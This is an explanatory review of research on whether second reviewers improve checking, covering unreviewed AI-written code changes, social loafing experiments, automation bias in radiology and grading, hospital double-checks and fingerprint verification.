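Many AI-written changes in open-source projects get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no review of any kind, and people helped review only 16%.

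People may still check AI-written code about as often as other code. In projects with both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to AI tools, such as a request to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. Counting every human comment as an independent check would therefore overstate how much people evaluated the AI's work.

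*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that this result is based on 278,790 conversations. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the number of rounds was about the same for both kinds of code. Extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more defects or that the code was harder to understand.

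Reviewers may also have to check AI-written corrections. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviewers who saw the fixes spent 5.5% longer on each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work too. Hiding the fixes unless a reviewer opened them removed the delay.

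In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. This rate is relevant to teams that might use an AI instead of a second human reviewer, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because developers may reject good suggestions or accept bad ones.

None of these studies compared one human reviewer with two on the same AI-written code, or measured what share of its defects human reviewers caught. The Lucent result is a weak guide because those reviewers prepared separately and then discussed the code line by line. At a company where half of all changes already get a silent approval, a second reviewer might just add another silent approval. A company could test whether a second reviewer helps by randomly assigning AI-written changes to one or two reviewers, then counting the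 true defects the reviewers find and the bugs that appear after release.

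## Do reviewers try less hard when someone else is checking?

A colleague who approves code without comment may have read it carefully, or may have assumed that someone else would catch any problems. Psychologists describe two ways that sharing a check can weaken it. In social loafing, people put less effort into a task because others share it, so a reviewer might only skim the code. In diffusion of responsibility, people feel less responsible because others could also act, so a reviewer might not open the file at all. The two often occur together, since people who feel less responsible have less reason to work hard.

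The term "social loafing" comes from a 1979 paper by Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins, who found that people clapped more quietly in a group than alone. The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from experiments that John Darley and Latané ran in the late 1960s to find out why witnesses to an emergency are less likely to help when others are present.

To show that reviewers are loafing, researchers need to compare them with people who do the same job alone. If a second reviewer works faster than the first, the second may be loafing, or the first may be working unusually hard. Sharing a task can increase effort, for example when people compete with a partner or try to make up for a weak one.

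### Two people monitoring the same machine

Much of the experimental work on shared checking comes from the Technical University of Berlin. In 2016, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, asked 36 people, nearly all students, to run a simulated control room at a chemical plant. Participants ordered supplies, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. Checking a diagnosis meant clicking on two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for monitoring the system. The others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring it too, and that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second human checker when one was already monitoring the machine.

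Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner checked 85, or 25% fewer. Together, two partners covered 125. If each had worked as hard as a person alone, and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain, and the remaining 13 extra checks could have been due to chance. The pairs were ahead for roughly the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more, and most of the difference disappeared.

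The automated system never made a mistake in that experiment, so the results show how much people checked but not how many errors they would catch. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. In two experiments, people who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The pair's combined performance was no better than one person's.

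By the earlier break-even calculation, a 25% fall in the share of failures each person catches cancels the whole benefit of a second independent person only if each would catch about 90% of failures alone. The experiments found no advantage for pairs, so either the people working alone were already very good, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

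Other participants in the 2018 study also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone. As pairs, they did better than one person. This is strong evidence that being individually identifiable matters, because both groups with partners shared the task but differed in the evaluation they expected. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier Berlin experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, also found that people with a partner checked less, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

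Loafing could do more harm in larger groups. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that if each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, a team of two or three does better than one person but a larger team eventually does worse. For example, suppose one person catches 90% of failures, and each added person lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points. If their misses are independent, two people together catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6% and five catch only 83%. The 15% figure is an assumption, and the Berlin experiments tested only pairs.

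### Two-person aircrews

Adding a second crew member also did not help in a flight simulation, although loafing may not have been the reason. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events such as a gauge entering its danger zone. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and maps were always right.

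On average, participants failed to respond to 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If each member of a pair had independently missed events at the average rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would probably have shown up in a study of this size.

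But the co-pilot was not a full second reviewer, because the pilot made all the responses and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as help monitor the instruments. The experiment did not measure how often either of them looked at the gauges, so the co-pilot may have been loafing, busy with the arithmetic, or as willing as the pilot to trust the aid.

Explaining automation bias to participants worked better than adding a second person. Participants who learned about both kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Simply telling participants they must verify every instruction had no significant effect.

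Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found automation bias in two-person crews of trained pilots. As Skitka notes, however, the simulation had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. The results show that a second pilot does not eliminate these errors, but without that comparison they cannot show whether a second pilot reduces them.

People may also hand responsibility to the machine. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the automated aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Among the students with the aid, those who said it let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even the first human reviewer can feel like a backup to the machine.

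### One inspector after another

Most organisations that add a second reviewer have the two people work in turn, and the experiments on this arrangement are more encouraging. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had people check the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. As Cymek describes the results, neither inspector loafed when the second could not see the first's verdicts. Second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and found fewer defects than people working alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the task they alone were responsible for. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

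Cymek then tested whether the same thing happens when people have only one task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared 36 times, while ignoring the similar letter F. Each image stayed blurred until they moved a small window over it with the mouse, which let the software record how long they searched and how much of the image they uncovered. A frame that changed colour put them under mild time pressure. The experiment compared one human with two and did not involve AI.

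None of the 60 participants in the first version could see a partner's marks. The table gives averages for each block of 80 images, which contained nine targets.

| | One person alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found (of 9) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Search time per image | 8.0 seconds | Not significantly different | Not significantly different | 15.3 seconds |

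The pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. Two independent people who each found 40% would be expected to find about 64% between them. The pairs did slightly better because each partner found a few more targets than people working alone, though that difference may be due to chance. Two independent inspectors with the partners' own detection rates would have found about 73%, so the partners' errors were almost independent and there was no sign of loafing.

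Over the whole experiment, the second inspector added about 11 targets and 1.4 false alarms in roughly 39 minutes of searching, or about three and a half minutes per extra target. This trade-off was much better than in Dutch breast screening, where a second radiologist added several false alarms for every extra cancer, but the inspectors in the experiment were looking for a clearly defined letter.

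The partners in this experiment never worked together. Cymek told participants they had a partner and later combined the results of people in the two positions. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people become careless when they believe someone else will check, but it doesn't show how real partners influence each other over months or years.

### When the second inspector can see the marks

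The second version had 57 participants. First inspectors believed a partner would see their marks, and second inspectors saw marks they believed were their partner's. Those marks actually came from a script that identified every target in the first three blocks and none in the fourth.

Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds, a significant difference. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either, so the gap does not prove that the second inspectors were loafing. The first inspectors may have caused part of it by working harder because they knew someone would see their results.

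Some evidence suggests that the second inspectors knew they were trying less hard. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they agreed less strongly than the first inspectors did, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The shorter searches did little measurable harm. In the fourth block, where the script marked nothing, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine targets, compared with 3.21 for people working alone. The pairs found 6.06. Second inspectors also made 0.42 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 1.58 for people working alone and 3.84 for first inspectors. They may have made fewer because they searched less thoroughly, or because they wanted stronger evidence before adding a mark to what looked like an expert's work.

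These results may not apply to ordinary partners. The real first inspectors found only about 45% of the targets, so a second inspector who saw their actual marks would have had much more reason to keep searching. The experiment also tested the second inspectors' ability to find missed targets only in the last quarter of the session, using nine targets.

### Looking without seeing

Reviewers can pay less attention even when they search for just as long and over just as large an area. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half saw marks that they believed came from an industrial robot that had inspected the boards first. The marks, again scripted, were correct for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

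Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area and said they had worked equally hard. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. The study did not measure attention directly, and a difference of about one defect between two small groups is modest evidence.

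If this explanation is right, an organisation cannot rely on time records to show that its reviewers are paying attention. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "algorithmic loafing" for a similar problem, in which people follow a machine's recommendations without thinking them through.

The students were still useful as a first human check on the robot. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and an average student found about two-thirds of the remaining five, which would raise the total to about 94. If the students had lost no attention, the total would have been about 95. Loafing therefore reduced the benefit of adding a human, but most of the benefit remained. However, the robot never marked a harmless area, so the experiment did not test whether students would remove false alarms.

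### Why the results differ

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare and reported that none had found two people better than one at detecting errors. Their review predates Cymek's 2024 experiments, and its conclusion is more negative than Cymek's account of the 2022 experiments. The Berlin results suggest that the benefit of a second person depends on how people share the check.

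| Experiment | Arrangement | Individual effort or detection, compared with working alone | Pair, compared with one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room, 2016 | At the same time, team evaluation | 25% fewer checks | No significant difference |
| Control room, 2018 | At the same time, team evaluation | 25% fewer failures found | No better |
| Control room, 2018 | At the same time, individual feedback | Similar | Better |
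| Chemical quality, 2022 | In turn, verdicts hidden | No reduction | Better |
| Chemical quality, 2022 | In turn, reliable partner's verdicts visible | Second inspector checked much less | Better |
| Simulated mammograms, 2024 | In turn, verdicts hidden | No reduction | Better (71% found, against 40%) |
| Simulated mammograms, 2024 | In turn, reliable partner's verdicts visible | No significant reduction | Better (67% found, against 36%) |

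The evidence is clearest for individual evaluation, because the 2018 study varied it while keeping the task the same. But team evaluation does not always lead to loafing. Participants in the first mammogram experiment also expected the researchers to judge only the team's result, and they worked as hard as people who worked alone.

One possible reason is that they worked in turn, while the control-room partners worked at the same time. But the kind of task may matter more. In the 2016 control room, the machine was always right, so checking it never turned up an error. In the mammogram experiment, one person found only 40% of the targets, so a second search was clearly worthwhile. Earlier research on loafing has found that people hold back less on difficult tasks, where they can see that their contribution is needed. No experiment here compared the two arrangements on the same task, so the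 two explanations are hard to separate.

A partner's reliability also seems to matter. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that person was less reliable. In another study, participants looked for flaws in metal parts, and some were told that their partner was very experienced. They found as many flaws as those who weren't told this, probably because both groups could see that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws, which outweighed the partner's reputation.

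Easing off behind a reliable partner can be a reasonable use of time, since few errors are left to find. But the second reviewer then risks being least attentive when a normally reliable colleague or AI performs badly. Cymek's script simulated this by suddenly missing every target in the last block. Seeing a partner's verdicts makes it easier to judge how reliable they are, but may also directly influence the second reviewer's judgement, which is a separate problem from loafing.

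Competing work may explain why second inspectors eased off more in the 2022 experiment, when they had two other tasks, than in the 2024 one, when they had none. The experiments also differed in other ways. In the chemical task, an alert indicated only that a product was faulty, so inspectors had to check every measurement to confirm it, while a mark on a mammogram showed exactly where to look.

All these results come from short laboratory sessions, and participants knew that researchers were recording their behaviour. Cymek suggests that loafing could be greater at work, where people feel less observed. But professionals may try harder than students because a mistake could hurt someone, so the laboratory results could overstate or understate loafing at work.

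### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, usually with no AI involved. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the original order without cues from the first. In a "primed" check, the first nurse's information or behaviour influences the second, for example if the first reads out the dose and the second agrees.

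Most hospital checks seem to be primed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, reports that nurses observed by Westbrook and colleagues carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors, so a hospital that counted signatures could have recorded high compliance with no clear benefit.

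There were too few independent checks for that finding to show that they fail. Another systematic review, described in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared either did not define independent checking or did not investigate how often nurses checked independently, so in many of them the second check may have been only a formality.

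Nurses sometimes cut checks short for reasons other than expecting a colleague to do the work. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Nurses said they lacked the people and time for independent checks, and some thought the checks were pointless for familiar medicines and patients. One said of a dose unchanged for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Hiring more staff might give nurses time for the checks, but it would not persuade those who think the checks are unnecessary.

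Other interviews have found signs closer to social loafing and diffusion of responsibility. Cymek cites studies in which healthcare staff described feeling less responsible when someone else would also check, and deferring to colleagues with more authority. Deference could make a second check fail even when the checker tries hard, for example if a junior nurse checks carefully and notices a problem but assumes that a senior colleague must be right.

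Staff can also skip most of a check they are capable of doing. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants identified or avoided a median of six of eight errors and hazards involving opioid medicines, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% of participants did. They may not have known the full procedure, so the result does not establish that they were relying on someone else.

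Comparisons between hospitals are harder to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk medicines during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with those that double-checked every medicine. If double-checking the other medicines explained the difference, units with no double check at all should have done even worse, but their odds were not significantly higher than those of the units that checked everything. Units with many errors may have introduced checks in response, or some units may have recorded their errors more thoroughly.

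### When a whole team is asked to review

Diffusion of responsibility is easier to see when no specific person is assigned the job. At Meta, programmers can ask a whole team to review a code change instead of choosing one person. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* that each team member was waiting for someone else to respond.

A randomised trial with 12,500 programmers tested this. In half of the trial, review requests sent to a team were handled as usual. In the other half, software also assigned a named reviewer, chosen at random from the three people it ranked as best suited to the change. Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review, including waiting time, by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they did not seem to be rushing. Changes that already had a named reviewer took no longer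 than before, although one programmer had worried that the new assignments would delay other reviews.

The trial measured delay rather than defects, so it does not show that named reviewers caught more bugs. The circuit-board experiment suggests that steady viewing time is weak evidence that they were equally careful. The trial also did not test the effect of adding a reviewer, because one person's approval was enough in both halves and the software only made it clearer who should give it.

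Reviews may have been faster partly because the software chose better reviewers, picking people who knew the code or had worked with its author. But in an earlier trial at Meta, better recommendations alone did not significantly shorten reviews. This makes it more likely that naming a responsible person sped them up.

Teams of AI agents might have a similar problem if each agent leaves the checking to the others.

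## Does seeing an earlier answer weaken the check?

In Cymek's experiment, second inspectors who saw what they believed were a partner's marks searched for less time than first inspectors, possibly because they were loafing. But seeing an earlier answer can also lead a reviewer to repeat its mistakes, even if they check as carefully as someone working alone.

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram on which a colleague has marked a spot in the left breast. The mark draws attention to that spot, so the radiologist may overlook a tumour in the right breast. The mark may also cause what psychologists call anchoring, in which people start from someone else's figure or verdict and adjust it too little. Disagreeing may also be harder than agreeing, because the radiologist may have to explain the disagreement, do extra paperwork or contradict a senior colleague.

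Remedies for loafing may not help with these problems. Individual feedback, for example, can make people try harder, but a reviewer misled by an earlier answer may already be trying hard.

A 1967 book on errors in radiology introduced the term "alliterative error" for cases in which a second radiologist reads an earlier report and adopts its conclusion, according to Cooper and colleagues. When the earlier answer comes from a machine, the same influence contributes to automation bias.

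### How much a wrong suggestion can influence an expert

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the simulated-AI experiment described earlier, also tested less experienced radiologists. Participants used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each mammogram looked, and were shown suggestions they believed came from a real AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

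| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but more experienced radiologists were somewhat less likely to be misled when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it rated a scan as more suspicious than it was.

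The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. Radiologists can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a cleaner comparison, because the same nine people read each brain scan with and without the AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers correctly gave a normal rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers. These groups were small, but the fall among inexperienced readers is unlikely to be due to chance.

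Both experiments tested a first human reviewer checking an AI. The EU's AI Act addresses the same situation by requiring companies that provide high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. But awareness may not be enough, because participants in the flight simulation described earlier who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the automated aid failed to announce.

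### The Strasbourg experiment

The Strasbourg experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, whose overall counts appeared earlier, tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. The paper lists Hera-MI, which makes the AI, as an author affiliation.

Five radiologists and the AI each marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists then read every woman's mammograms with one set of these marks already on the screen. They could keep, remove or add marks, and their decision was final. A random draw determined whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source. Each second reader judged both breasts of every woman, for a total of 1,760 double readings.

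| First reading | Number | Second readers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Correctly flagged a cancer | 316 | 13 (4.1%) |
| Correctly found no cancer | 998 | 55 (5.5%) |

Almost all the overall improvement came from fewer false alarms. The second readers found 38% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, although radiologists working alone found about 84% of all the cancers. The missed cancers were probably harder to see, but the lack of a mark may also have reassured the second readers.

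Second readers were more willing to overrule the AI's reading than a colleague's. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a colleague had, mainly because second readers dismissed the AI's false alarms.

That may be because some of the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise, and not necessarily because the radiologists were more sceptical of it. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. If human first readers rarely flagged such calcium deposits, their false alarms would have been harder to dismiss.

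Second readers also wrongly dismissed 13 cancers, all of which the AI had flagged. In six of these cases the readers did not know that the marks came from an AI, so distrust of AI cannot fully explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours may have been subtle, that the boxes may have fitted them badly, or that the many false alarms may have overloaded the readers.

Second readers seemed to do better when they knew who had read first. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. These are shares of all cases, including those with no error to correct, so they are much lower than the correction rates in the table. Final decisions were also more accurate when second readers knew who had read first, so they were not just changing more answers at random.

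The paper's separate accuracy figures suggest that a radiologist who read second improved accuracy much more after an AI than after another radiologist. Accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.8% when the radiologist was the first human to check an AI's reading, and from 84.5% to 85.0% when the radiologist was the second human and no AI was involved. These figures do not exactly match the counts in the table, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

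All the second readers in Strasbourg saw an earlier answer, so the experiment can show which answers they were more likely to change, but not whether they would have done better without seeing one.

### The same reviewer after a more accurate first opinion

About a quarter of the first readings in Strasbourg were wrong. Overall, the second readers corrected 48% of these errors and changed 5.2% of the correct readings to wrong ones.

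Now suppose the first opinion is wrong only 5% of the time. By the error-rate formula, out of 1,000 first opinions, the second reader would correct about 24 of the 50 errors but create about 49 new ones, raising the total to 75. With these correction and harm rates, the second reader reduces errors only if the first opinion is wrong more than about 9.8% of the time.

The Strasbourg harm rate is probably too high for ordinary screening. After Sossavi and colleagues reweighted their results to a realistic cancer rate, the final decisions would have recalled 168 of every 1,000 women when a radiologist read first and 208 when the AI did. In Cooper and colleagues' data, English clinics recalled about 41 per 1,000. The Strasbourg readers knew that no patient would face an unnecessary test, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. If 5% of initial answers were wrong and readers corrected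 the same share of errors as in Strasbourg, their harm rate would have to fall to about 2.5% for them to break even.

### Teachers and unfair marks

Teachers in Greece responded differently to an AI's mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

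The earlier mark was always wrong. In one version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8. In the other, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2. The teachers were given a list showing which answers were correct, and then gave their own mark.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair mark, AI's suggestion |
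|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. The difference was 0.20 points in the simple averages and 0.30 after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics. The paper's headline result, a 22% larger gap, is based on the adjusted figure. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

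The teachers had the information they needed to work out a fair mark, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as competence. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, but the difference was smaller when its mark was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, however, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

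The experiment does not show how much the suggested mark itself influenced teachers, because no group graded the work without one. Some teachers may have disagreed with the researchers about the fair mark, for example because they wanted to reward effort. The estimate of the label's effect is more reliable, because teachers in both groups saw the same work and the same suggested mark.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology seemed most likely to leave the AI's harsh mark in place. But the differences between groups were uncertain, so this is weak evidence that people confident with technology make worse reviewers.

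### When disagreeing takes extra work

Small inconveniences can also discourage people from overruling an AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each person saw ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, which contained four wrong figures.

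Half the participants only had to say when a figure was wrong, while the others also had to type the right one. This extra step led people to reject fewer figures and accept more wrong ones.

The reviewers who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, so the extra step did not make them less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to type, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. Such a requirement could help when an AI makes few errors, because reviewers then have many more correct answers to wrongly reject than errors to fix. It would be a poor choice if a missed error could do serious harm.

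Carelessness does not seem to explain most of the mistakes. Participants spent the same average time, 55 seconds, on the tables they judged correctly as on those they got wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, although it was only £0.75. Effort may still have mattered somewhat, since people who spent longer on the task as a whole were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

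Knowledge mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. A second reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would probably accept the same wrong figures, even without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Why some reviewers resist AI and others follow it

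The Strasbourg and Dratsch results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments made different comparisons. The Strasbourg experiment compared responses to an AI's errors with responses to a colleague's, while Dratsch and colleagues compared responses to right and wrong suggestions. Even in the Strasbourg experiment, second readers left 52% of the wrong first readings uncorrected. People may distrust an AI more than a colleague and still give its wrong answers too much weight.

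*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found, as described earlier, that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. This is compatible with automation bias. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, the AI puts it at 80%, and the best estimate from all the evidence is 70%. A radiologist who moves to 50% has underused the AI. But if the AI mistakenly makes the same prediction about a healthy patient, that radiologist's estimate still rises by 30 percentage points.

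Reviewers may also be less swayed by an AI when they know its weaknesses. The Strasbourg readers had a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and they saw many of its false alarms. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment first saw ten correct suggestions, and the Greek teachers knew nothing about the AI's record. This could explain why telling the Strasbourg readers that an AI had read first helped them, while a similar label led the teachers to correct less of a harsh error.

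Beck and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. In their experiment, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no significant difference to how people judged the rest. But participants may not have noticed that the early figures were wrong, in which case they would have learned nothing about the AI's reliability.

The kind of error probably matters too. A false alarm on a mammogram gives the second reader a particular spot to examine and perhaps reject, but a miss marks no spot, so the reader has to search the whole image again. This fits the small fall in misses in Strasbourg. However, no experiment here has tested all these explanations with the same reviewers.

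### What happens when screening hides the first verdict

The most direct test is to hide the earlier answer from some reviewers and compare their results with those of reviewers who can see it. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues that did this in routine breast screening. The programme switched between blinded and unblinded second reading each month, across 87,487 mammograms. The table compares this study with the English data from Cooper and colleagues. Both sets of data are about adding a second human reader without AI.

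| Programme | Cancers found, first verdict hidden | Cancers found, first verdict visible | Healthy women recalled, verdict hidden | Healthy women recalled, verdict visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 83.1% | 75.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| England | 82.4% | 82.6% | 3.1% | 3.3% |

In the Netherlands, the programme found a larger share of cancers when the first verdict was hidden, but it also recalled more healthy women. It found about 0.9 more cancers and made about 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. In England, the share of cancers found was almost the same either way, and slightly fewer healthy women were recalled with the verdict hidden.

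The rules for disagreements probably explain some of this difference. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged, so the second radiologist could change the result only when the first had found nothing suspicious. The lower detection rate with visible verdicts therefore suggests that seeing the first verdict made second radiologists less likely to flag scans that the first had not.

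English clinics sent disagreements to arbitration, so second readers had more influence over scans that the first reader had flagged for recall. At women's first screenings, second readers agreed with 74.7% of the first reader's recalls when they could see the verdict and 69.8% when they could not. A second reader who copied a mistaken recall could prevent the arbitration that might have reversed it. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not they could see the verdict.

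It is less clear why a visible "no recall" seemed to influence Dutch readers but not English ones. A Dutch radiologist who disagreed was deciding to recall the woman, while an English reader who disagreed was only asking for another opinion. Disagreeing may therefore have felt more serious in the Netherlands. The English comparison is also weaker, because most centres used only one of the two methods and may have differed in other ways.

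Klompenhouwer and colleagues later estimated what arbitration would have done in the Dutch programme by asking a third radiologist to judge the old disagreements. With arbitration, the programme would have found 76% of cancers using blinded reading and 72.7% using unblinded reading, and blinded reading would have led to slightly fewer recalls. Arbitration would therefore have removed more than half of blinded reading's advantage in finding cancers, but blinded reading would no longer have led to more recalls. The third radiologist's decisions affected no patients, so real arbitrators might have chosen differently.

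### Fingerprints and a shared mistake

Fingerprint examiners have a similar system. A computer searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, and an examiner decides whether any of the candidates match. A second examiner then verifies the match, often knowing what the first decided.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, had 169 examiners each independently compare about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of about 0.1%. No two examiners made the same false match. One of the six pairs, for example, went to 30 examiners, and only one declared a match. This suggests that an independent second examiner would usually have caught these errors.

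Examiners were much more likely to miss a real match, wrongly ruling one out in 7.5% of comparisons. On some prints, many examiners made the same error. For one badly distorted print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly ruled out the match and none identified it. Hiding the first verdict would do little to correct an error that most examiners make independently.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) found the same pattern among 156 examiners using candidates from a newer, larger FBI database. No two examiners made the same false match, but other examiners repeated 15% of the mistakes in which someone ruled out a real match.

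Ulery and colleagues point out that examiners who only ever verify matches will know what the first examiner decided, even if the laboratory hides that examiner's name or notes. To make verification blind, the laboratory also has to give them comparisons in which the first examiner found no match or could not decide.

Verifiers who know the earlier verdict can still catch false matches. In *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014), examiners checked other examiners' decisions. In 15 verifications of false matches, they never confirmed the mistake. When they also saw that someone else had already verified the match, they confirmed the mistake in 3 of 85 verifications. The difference is too small to show that the extra verdict did any harm, since a 3.5% error rate would often produce no errors in 15 attempts.

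The test may also have been too easy. Many of the original mistakes looked like clerical errors, such as recording the left index finger instead of the right. A verifier could spot these more easily than a false match between two similar prints.

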